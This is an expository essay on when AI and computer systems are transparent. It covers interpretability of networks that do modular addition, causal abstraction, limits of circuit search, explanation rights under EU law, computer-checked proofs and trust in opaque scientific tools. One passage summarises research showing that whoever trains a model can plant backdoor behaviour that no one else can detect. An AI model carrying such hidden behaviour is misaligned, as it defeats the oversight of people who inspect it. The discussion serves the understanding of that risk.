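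The network memorised its training pairs before it learned this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800. After some 1,400 passes it had memorised these, but it still got most other pairs wrong. Over the next 8,000 passes, it still answered the training pairs correctly while the circles gradually formed in its weights. It learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes, as it lost what it had memorised. Someone who watched only its answers to the training pairs would have seen no change while one algorithm replaced another.

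Besides having all the weights, Nanda and colleagues therefore had to know the trigonometry, notice the waves, and test their idea by changing the network. They say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They reported that some of these networks used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which they named the *clock*. In other networks, they fixed the attention patterns so that both numbers always counted equally. These networks appeared to use a different method, named the *pizza*.

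The pizza averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. In symbols,

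```
midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

The part in brackets gives the direction of the line and depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two numbers are and is 0 if they are exactly opposite. On the clock face, 12 and 6 add up to 6, while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for both sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor is close to 0 for pairs that are nearly opposite, which makes their sums hard to distinguish. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right. With three circles, it got more than 90% right.

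The two methods also need different operations. The clock has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do through its attention patterns. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|.

A clock network and a pizza network that both always add correctly give the same answers, but their scores should differ. In a pizza network, the score for the right answer should fall as the two numbers being added move apart on the circle, while in a clock network it should stay the same. For one of the networks with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several methods in parallel, and others that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of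 circles.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the *Chinese remainder theorem*. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10.

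This works because 7 times 13 is 91. Since 59 is prime, a network cannot split addition modulo 59 in the same way. But each circle can narrow the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the networks all used the same method. They examined the inputs to the neurons for one circle, across all 3,481 pairs, in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the clock network had already added the angles, these inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a disc, which is what averaging produces. The researchers also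 found almost no difference between the two types across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

The later papers agree with the original account that the networks place numbers on circles and combine several circles to single out the answer. They disagree about how the networks get from the positions of the two numbers to the position of their sum. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the 2023 tests correctly showed which circles mattered but did not rule out a mistake about that step. In that case, whether anyone had recovered the algorithm by 2023 depends on how detailed the description has to be.

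A network that learns its own positions for the numbers uses only a few circles, while some simpler networks use every possible circle. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the networks differ, or how many neurons each circle needs.

The general idea holds well beyond the original network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circles in networks trained on modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates a picture of the answer.

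### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

In the loop program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the compiler decides which part of the memory holds the running total. A trained network doesn't come with a mapping from an algorithm's variables to parts of the network, so researchers have to propose one and test it. Many use a definition called *causal abstraction*.

Suppose a network takes two pairs of shapes as input and returns 1 if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm would check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. If the network works this way, some part of its activity should represent whether the first pair matches.

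Researchers can test this by copying that activity from one run into another. Suppose the network is given two squares, followed by a circle and a star. The first pair matches and the second does not, so it returns 0. The researchers then copy in the activity from a run in which the first pair did not match. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to 1, as it would if neither pair matched. Replacing the "Texas" features in Claude with "California" features was a similar test.

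An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, for every allowed change i,

```
τ(run of the network with change i) = run of the algorithm with change ω(i)
```

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. If we change the network, run it and translate the result with τ, we must get the same state as if we had translated the change with ω and then run the changed algorithm. This requirement can distinguish algorithms that share an input-output function, and it is meant to rule out what *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls "just-so" stories, which have nothing to do with the network's internal workings.

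*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to define when a system carries out an algorithm. It discusses a network trained on a version of the matching task. Researchers found no separate sets of neurons that stood for the two comparisons, but they found the comparisons after rotating the axes. For example, if two neurons have activities u and v, one comparison might be stored in u + v and the other in u − v, with neither neuron standing for a comparison by itself. The translation may therefore have to recombine neurons before it assigns meanings, and whether the network counts as carrying out the algorithm can depend heavily on how much recombining we allow.

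### Many explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had six hidden neurons in two layers and computed exclusive-or. They tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that gave all the right answers by themselves.

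They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations that were consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network that responded to changes as the algorithms predicted. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

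When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

Part of this variety comes from the tests and not from the network. Suppose we take the exclusive-or network that counts the 1s, give it a spare copy of each hidden unit, and halve the outgoing weights:

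```
y = ½·h1 − h2 + ½·h1′ − h2′
```

Any pair made up of h1 or its copy and h2 or its copy can compute exclusive-or on its own, if we count any output above 0.25 as a 1. These four pairs are four circuits, but the network has only one method, which it carries out twice.

Describing every neuron as a logical operation also creates competing interpretations. The unit h1 has the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. We could call it OR if we treat both 1 and 2 as "true", or AND if we treat only 2 as "true". Only OR fits the rest of the calculation in the original network, but both can fit in a network with spare neurons. The best description is that h1 counts the 1s, which a search limited to logical operations cannot find.

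Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for many purposes, but it does not help someone who wants functional transparency. If two explanations describe different algorithms at the same level of detail, someone who cannot choose between them does not know which algorithm the network carries out.

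### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem gets worse if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.

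For example, each of the 12,769 input pairs produces its own pattern of activity in the modular addition network. We could write a table that lists every pattern and assigns a value to each variable in some algorithm, such as one that starts at a and counts upwards b times. Whenever the test changed one of these variables, we could use the table to find a pattern of activity that produced the required answer. The network would then appear to count upwards, even though the counting steps came entirely from the table. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar objections, in 1988 and 1992, to the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto that computation.

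Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. In one of their tasks, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it must continue with "Juana". They trained a flexible translation between a simple algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The models' answers changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of the tests.

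Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as the rotation in the matching task. With this restriction, Sutter and colleagues got a nearly perfect match only for a fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. Others restrict the translation further. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses only linear maps that cannot magnify their input.

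However, Sutter and colleagues point out that networks need not store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe a nonlinear case in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a pattern of activity showed which symbol it stood for, and its size showed the symbol's position in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a translation's simplicity against its accuracy, and they conclude that researchers have to choose the restriction case by case.

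Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on which translations we allow. But once we have chosen the translations, it is a matter of fact which algorithms match the network. Some choices are also better than others, because a translation should not itself perform computation that we attribute to the network.

A translation may be supplying the answers itself if it fails on new cases or is complicated enough to store them. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible translation on names that had not appeared in its training data, and it did badly. Nanda and colleagues' translation uses the sines and cosines of only five circles, too few to store a table of 12,769 answers. As it predicted, deleting these circles ruined the network's performance and deleting the others did not. The same translation would almost certainly fail on a network with random weights.

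There can be a fact about which algorithm a network carries out, but only once we have settled how detailed the description should be and how complicated the translation between the algorithm and the network may be. Ordinary programs also require a choice about detail, but programmers and compilers have already settled the translation. The fact may also be less specific than it seems. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an algorithm and a network can agree perfectly under corresponding changes without this showing where in the network each variable is.

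### How hard the search can be

The exclusive-or network that Méloux and colleagues searched has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep, and a computer can try them all. That is impossible for a network with 227,000 weights, where the number of choices has about 68,000 digits.

A cleverer method might avoid trying every choice, but there are limits to what such methods can achieve. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied these limits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Méloux and colleagues cite this work as showing that finding circuits is computationally hard, and suggest that this difficulty may set a fundamental limit on this kind of research.

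Hardness results of this sort usually concern the worst case. They imply that no efficient method works for *every* network, assuming that certain famous problems have no efficient solution. They don't establish how hard the search is for the networks that training produces. Factoring large numbers, for example, seems to be hard in general, but a 1 followed by 300 zeros is easy to factor because it is 2^300 times 5^300. The network that learned to add modulo 113 is a similar case. Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves and measured them with a standard technique called a Fourier transform. They had a good idea of what to look for and did not search through the network's circuits.

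However, nothing guarantees that a trained network will have such convenient regularities, or that anyone will recognise them. The translation of the Breakout network into Python suggests that AI systems may be able to recognise more of them than people can, although a model had written that network's weights directly.

Someone could also make a network hard to understand on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a network can sometimes plant behaviour in it that nobody else can feasibly detect. For some types of network, this is true even if others have all the weights and the training data. Like the proofs about obfuscation, this proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

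In such a case there is a definite fact about what the network does, and the person who planted the behaviour knows it, but no one else could discover it by any feasible search. The theorem shows that even someone who has all the weights and inspects them at length cannot, in general, be sure of having found everything a network might do. It does not show that ordinary training ever produces such behaviour by accident.

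Checking an algorithm is easier than finding one, at least for a small network. Once Nanda and colleagues had proposed their formula, a computer could compare it with the network on all 12,769 input pairs almost instantly. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to test them all, so people would have to rely on samples or on a mathematical proof about the weights.

### Deep opacity and coarser descriptions

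Even if a computer found and checked an algorithm, the result might be too complicated for anyone to understand. In *Deep opacity and AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. In *shallow* opacity, the people a system affects do not know what it does. In *standard black box* opacity, the analysts do not know either. In *deep* opacity, the analysts "cannot possibly know what the system might do".

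A rejected loan applicant faces shallow opacity if the bank understands its program but does not explain it to her. Before 2023, the network that adds modulo 113 had standard black box opacity, since nobody knew how it worked. It did not have deep opacity, because analysts later learned how it worked and could always have tested it on every pair of inputs.

Whether large networks have deep opacity depends on what "cannot possibly" means, since the phrase is as ambiguous as "in principle". If it means that no human could take in the facts, deep opacity is close to Humphreys's essential opacity.

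One reply to Müller is that people can understand an algorithm without following every detail. Nobody can track 227,000 weights, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sums up the addition network's method as "representing numbers as rotations and composing these rotations together". Programmers do the same when they describe a program as mergesort and ignore how it moves items in memory. The description also does not have to be a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some networks in the 1990s read a sentence one word at a time, and researchers described them as moving between a limited number of states, as a turnstile moves between locked and unlocked.

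A coarse description can even be better than an exact one. Suppose a network adds every pair correctly except for 3 and 7, which it adds up to 11. The description "it adds by rotation, except that it returns 11 for 3 and 7" fits the network perfectly. The simpler description "it adds by rotation" is wrong about that pair, but it lets us call the network's answer a mistake. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case like this and suggest that the simpler description may explain more, for example if the larger system tends to correct the wrong answer.

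The reply works well if we want to know how a network generally produces its answers, but less well against Müller's claim, which concerns what a system *might* do. A coarse description leaves out details that may matter only for rare inputs. In the addition network, 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely fit the formula for a single circle. This does no harm, because anyone can check all the answers. In a network with too many inputs to check, such neurons could cause the behaviour people worry about. Planted behaviour that nobody can detect would be an extreme example. Analysts could therefore have a good deal of functional transparency and still not know everything the system might do.

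Some networks may not have a good coarse description. The rotation method is easy to grasp because mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry centuries earlier. A network that recognises faces may combine thousands of small cues in a way that can't be summarised much more briefly than by listing them all.

Most of the networks whose whole algorithm researchers have described are small and perform a single mathematical task. McCracken and colleagues used networks with at most four layers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 1,024 neurons in each layer. For large language models, researchers have recovered pieces of the algorithm, such as the two paths by which Claude adds two-digit numbers. Each piece describes one of the model's vast number of skills.

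Adding up such pieces may not describe the whole model. Methods for finding circuits usually return one circuit for each task, which assumes the model handles every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit for one version may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. A language model may therefore have several methods for what people consider one task, and a full account of its algorithm would have to include how it selects among them.

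## Which kind of transparency a task needs

Nobody can give a full account of a large language model's algorithm, but most people who deal with a program don't need one. Creel argues that making a system fully transparent would take all three kinds of transparency, but that one kind can be enough for a particular goal. For example, a company that wants to know whether it misrouted a customer's request needs the log of that run, and studying the model's weights would not help. She advises deciding what the knowledge is for and then pursuing the kind of transparency that serves that purpose. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that the best way to make a system transparent depends on what makes it opaque.

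### Opacity for different users

Facchini and Termine (2022) argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that whether a system is opaque depends on who is using it and why. Computer scientists usually regard a decision tree as more transparent than a deep neural network, because they want to check that the system works properly, and a tree is easier to check. But some scientists who study human vision see the network as more transparent because, unlike a list of rules, it can show them how something built a little like a brain might carry out the processes of vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find the tree and the network equally opaque, since both can predict the disease without revealing the mechanism.

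Facchini and Termine object that Creel's scheme covers only a system's inner workings and so neglects people like the biologist. Suppose her decision tree checks only whether the patient has a certain mutation. She can know its algorithm, its code and every detail of its runs, and still not know why the mutation makes people ill. Facchini and Termine use the term *link opacity* for cases like this, where a user can learn too little from a system about what it models.

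One could also say that the program is transparent but uninformative about the disease. This description seems clearer because it implies that the biologist will have to study cells to find the mechanism, since further work on the program won't reveal it.

### A refused telephone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

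Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and when she tried to enforce its decision, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

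The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, so the explanation has to be short and easy to understand. The Court concluded that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail.

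In Creel's terms, the customer is entitled to coarse functional transparency and one piece of run transparency, namely which of her data the program used. She does not need structural transparency. A full trace of her run would fail the Court's test even if every number in it were correct.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Suppose a company awards 20 points for each year at the current address and one point for each €1,000 of annual income, and accepts anyone with at least 70 points. A customer who has lived at her address for one year and earns €40,000 gets 60 points and is rejected. The company could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her with one more year at the same address.

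This is useful to her, but like LIME's output, it is only input-output knowledge near one case. A company that simply rejects everyone who has moved in the last 18 months could tell her the same thing. Under that rule, an income of €50,000 would have made no difference, whereas under the first rule it would also have got her the contract. So knowing what would have changed the result is not enough to know which principles the company applied.

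The company can easily add those principles if it uses a points table, but if it uses a large neural network, it may not know them itself, however many changes it tests. The judgment does not forbid such networks, but a company that uses one may struggle to give an explanation that is both short and true.

The customer also had reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her, since it had sent her a good score but treated her as a bad risk. A short explanation would not be enough to establish whether the company was being honest. A specialist could check by using the formula and the list of other people's scores to recalculate her score and see whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. The Court ruled that if a company thinks such material contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides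 how much the customer may see.

The customer therefore needs a few plain sentences, while the authority may need the exact formula and records of many runs. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the model it claimed could also help the authority, but it would explain nothing to the customer. This supports Creel's claim that different goals need different kinds of transparency, and Facchini and Termine's point that the kind needed also depends on the people involved.

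### Records under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more heavily on records. It classes credit scoring of individuals as "high-risk". Developers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Developers must also document the system's general logic, main design choices, and training methods and data. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

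The logs provide some run transparency, mostly for engineers and regulators. They don't have to record every number in a calculation, because the Act is concerned with events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The documentation provides functional transparency about the learning program, but not necessarily about the trained network.

Neither kind of record would much help the customer who lost her phone contract. The Act gives people like her a separate right to have the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements explained. That explanation is closer to what the Court required under the GDPR.

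### Proofs that are too long to read

A credit applicant needs an explanation she can understand, but a mathematician may first want to know only whether a theorem is true. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem raised the question of whether someone can know that a theorem is true from a computer's output.

Appel and Haken's proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. They showed that such a map must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. The computer then had to show that a map containing any of these arrangements needs five colours only if some smaller map does too. The smallest map therefore cannot contain any of them, and this contradiction proves that no map needs five colours. Duede and Davey describe the computer's task slightly differently, as checking that four colours suffice for each of 1,834 graphs. The task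 took more than a month of continuous computing.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem only as scientists know the result of an experiment. Their belief depended on the assumption that carefully written programs are reliable, much as a belief about the temperature depends on the thermometer being reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed. In a long proof, a mathematician often remembers having proved an earlier step and continues without testing her memory. Her reason for believing the step is the reasoning she remembers, not a fact about her brain. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely in the same way on reasoning a computer had carried out for them.

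Duede and Davey accept this argument, provided that the mathematicians know which algorithm the program carries out and how its code does so. Appel and Haken knew both, so they had functional and structural transparency. Duede and Davey don't require them to examine the run, because people may trust a program they understand unless they have a reason to think that the machine malfunctioned. This seems fair as a starting point, but an undetected hardware error is a real possibility in a month-long computation, and a second run on another machine is an easy precaution.

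Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that answers questions about map colouring. If it had never been wrong, it would give mathematicians good evidence. But Duede and Davey think it would not give them mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what reasoning it had carried out.

The network's opacity stops mattering if people can check what it produces. One of Duede and Davey's examples is the *cap set problem*. In its eight-dimensional version, the task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid of 3^8 = 6,561 so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap round the edges of the grid. The largest known set had 496 points until researchers used a language model to write programs that searched for bigger ones, and found a set of 512. Every pair of points has exactly one third point that would complete a line, so people can check the new set without understanding the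 language model, by going through the set's 130,816 pairs and making sure that the third point is never in the set.

When a proof is too long for people to check, a program called a *proof-checker* can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Mathematicians can understand the checker's algorithm and code, as Appel and Haken understood theirs. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know that a theorem is true from the checker's output, even if the system that found the proof is completely opaque and nobody could ever read the proof. This task requires functional and structural transparency about the checker, but no transparency about the system that found the proof.

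### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof released in November 2026 fits this argument closely. The *Riemann hypothesis*, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

and mathematicians extend it to other numbers, including complex ones. The points where it equals zero are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states that every zero has real part ½.

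On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

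A mathematician reading one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 136 years to read the first version and about 32 weeks to read the second. Nobody knows what algorithm Claude used to find its part of the argument. Neither fact weakens the proof, because its justification comes from the checker.

A Lean check still leaves some work to people. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, lists three possible problems. A proof might assume extra axioms. It might contain shortcuts, such as the placeholder `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. The theorem in Lean might also differ from the one in the title. A program can detect extra axioms and placeholders, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should.

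For the Riemann hypothesis, people had written such a statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The translation needs care because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has none at s = 1, where the sum grows without limit. Mathlib therefore has to assign it a value there, but its statement of the hypothesis excludes s = 1. Without that exclusion, an assigned value of 0 would make the formal statement false even if the hypothesis is true.

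The checker could also contain a mistake. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is adding safeguards to the official checker after investigating a problem with it. It is also supporting other groups that are developing new checkers, and plans to make it easier for users to choose which checker to use on a proof. Two checkers written separately are unlikely to contain the same mistake, and running them on different machines also guards against hardware faults.

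The checkers establish that the hypothesis is true, but someone who wants to know *why* it is true has to study the proof. Anthropic describes this kind of study in an earlier case, when Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but found a more modest result about the zeta function. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another staff member prepared a version for Lean. The mathematicians did not need to know how the network worked to understand the result. Only someone who wanted to know how Claude had come up with its ideas would need functional transparency about Claude.

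### Computational reliabilism

Most sciences have nothing like a proof-checker. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that scientists can still be justified in trusting opaque programs, a view called *computational reliabilism*. According to Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026), even if nobody knows how a program produced its output, a person is justified in believing that output if it comes from a reliable system, one that gives correct results most of the time.

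For Durán, a reliable program tends to give correct results across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Relying on such a program therefore involves more than trusting its track record, as philosophers sometimes describe it. Durán looks for evidence of reliability in how developers designed and tested the program, how well it fits with established science and expert knowledge, and whether other researchers have replicated and debated its results.

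Durán gives the example of a program with a good record but little other reason to trust it, a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It classified about 95% of the photographs correctly. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán argues that its outputs still don't justify any belief about whether someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no established science supports inferring it from the distance between a person's eyes.

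Durán adds that transparency would not have helped, because a list of the facial features the network used would only explain how it reached its high score. This is true of the network's basic flaw, but a list of features can reveal other flaws, as when LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting".

Durán presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, but some of his evidence depends on transparency. Developers cannot deal properly with kludges or formally verify a program without knowing a good deal about its code. Computational reliabilism therefore seems to free users from needing transparency, but often not developers.

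The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Durán mentions its inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms, which could have given a hospital reason to distrust it without reading its code. But repairing the machine required structural transparency. One fault was a counter that could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped a safety check.

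### Images of black holes

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) apply a similar view to the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world that together resolve as much detail as a single telescope the size of the Earth. The network collects only a small part of the information that such a telescope would, so many different images fit its data. Imaging programs must fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

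The scientists therefore made images of two black holes with several different programs and compared them. The programs generally produced a bright ring, which the scientists accepted as real. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied between programs, so the scientists treated them as artefacts.

Analysing the data this way is slow, and in 2025 the team was still publishing images from observations made in 2021. Machine learning could speed up the work, but some of the proposed methods are opaque. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust such a method without understanding it under certain conditions:

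1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They first test the method on cases where other methods have already given well-established results.
4. If they use it to go beyond such cases, its results agree with those of independent methods.

In a search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope pictures, more than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails. Astronomers used these to train a neural network, which then found another 2,487 possible trails. The astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701. They did not have to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could recognise one themselves. But they could not tell from this check how many trails the network had missed. To estimate that, they would need to compare its results with those of people who had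 searched the same pictures independently.

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does little harm when a network only helps scientists discover something and their justification for believing it comes from elsewhere. The asteroids and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both fit this description.

PRIMO, a method for making images of black holes, learned a set of basic patterns from 30,720 simulated pictures. To make an image, it finds the combination of these patterns that best fits the telescope data. In the simulations, certain fine details usually accompany certain broad shapes, so PRIMO can add details too small for the telescope to resolve. In 2023 its developers published an image of the black hole M87* that was about twice as sharp as the original.

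If a broad ring always has a thin bright inner edge in the simulations, PRIMO would add that edge even if the ring around the real black hole had none, and no one could detect the mistake from the telescope's data. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should not rely on details this fine, because no independent method can check them. PRIMO also builds on earlier results from the same observations, including an estimate of the black hole's mass, so its agreement with the earlier images is weaker evidence than it seems. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution, which avoids the problem of added detail.

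The asteroid finder is a deep neural network whose algorithm nobody knows in detail. Its confirmed results are still more trustworthy than the finest details in the images from PRIMO, which is not a deep neural network and whose algorithm scientists understand fairly well. Functional transparency therefore neither guarantees reliability nor is always necessary for it.

Doboszewski and Elder do think that scientists need to open one black box, the simulations of hot gas around a black hole that they use to interpret the images. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, scientists compared these simulations with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six variants did at first, but failed when the scientists ran them for longer. The error might lie in the physics, in one of the measurements or in the numerical methods, and nobody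 has yet been able to tell which. Independent checks showed that something was wrong, but the scientists need to know more about how the simulations work to fix it.

### When a good record is not enough

Creel had argued against relying on a record of success before these black hole studies, in a reply to Humphreys. Humphreys had suggested that where scientists cannot remove opacity, they should improve their models by trial and error and treat the connection between a model and its solutions as a black box. Creel agrees that a program's record matters, but she says that scientists also want to explain things and to find artefacts, and that they often have no way to check a result except by computing it.

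Creel's opening example challenges computational reliabilism, though she doesn't discuss that view. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, produces about 600 million collisions per second, and physicists keep the data from only about 100 of them. Some have considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep. Others dislike the idea, and Creel quotes a description of it as "a nightmare". Once the filter has discarded the data from a collision, nobody can check whether it contained something important.

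Physicists can test such a filter on simulated collisions, but only on the kinds they already know how to simulate. They could also keep a few discarded collisions at random and analyse them in another way. But if only one discarded collision in ten billion contained an unknown type of particle, and they kept ten per second, they would wait about 32 years on average to catch one. Both checks are therefore weakest for the events physicists most want to find. Knowing even roughly which features the filter responds to would help them judge what it might be missing. Creel notes that researchers have used methods like DeepDream to find this out for similar classifiers.

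Even good checks may show only that something is wrong. In a study that Doboszewski and Elder describe, a machine learning model estimated how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%, from a single galaxy in it. When the researchers tried the model on galaxies from a different set of simulations, it failed. That test was enough to warn them against using it on real galaxies. But to find out whether the model had learned a fact about galaxies or a quirk of one set of simulations, they would have needed to know what its estimates were based on.
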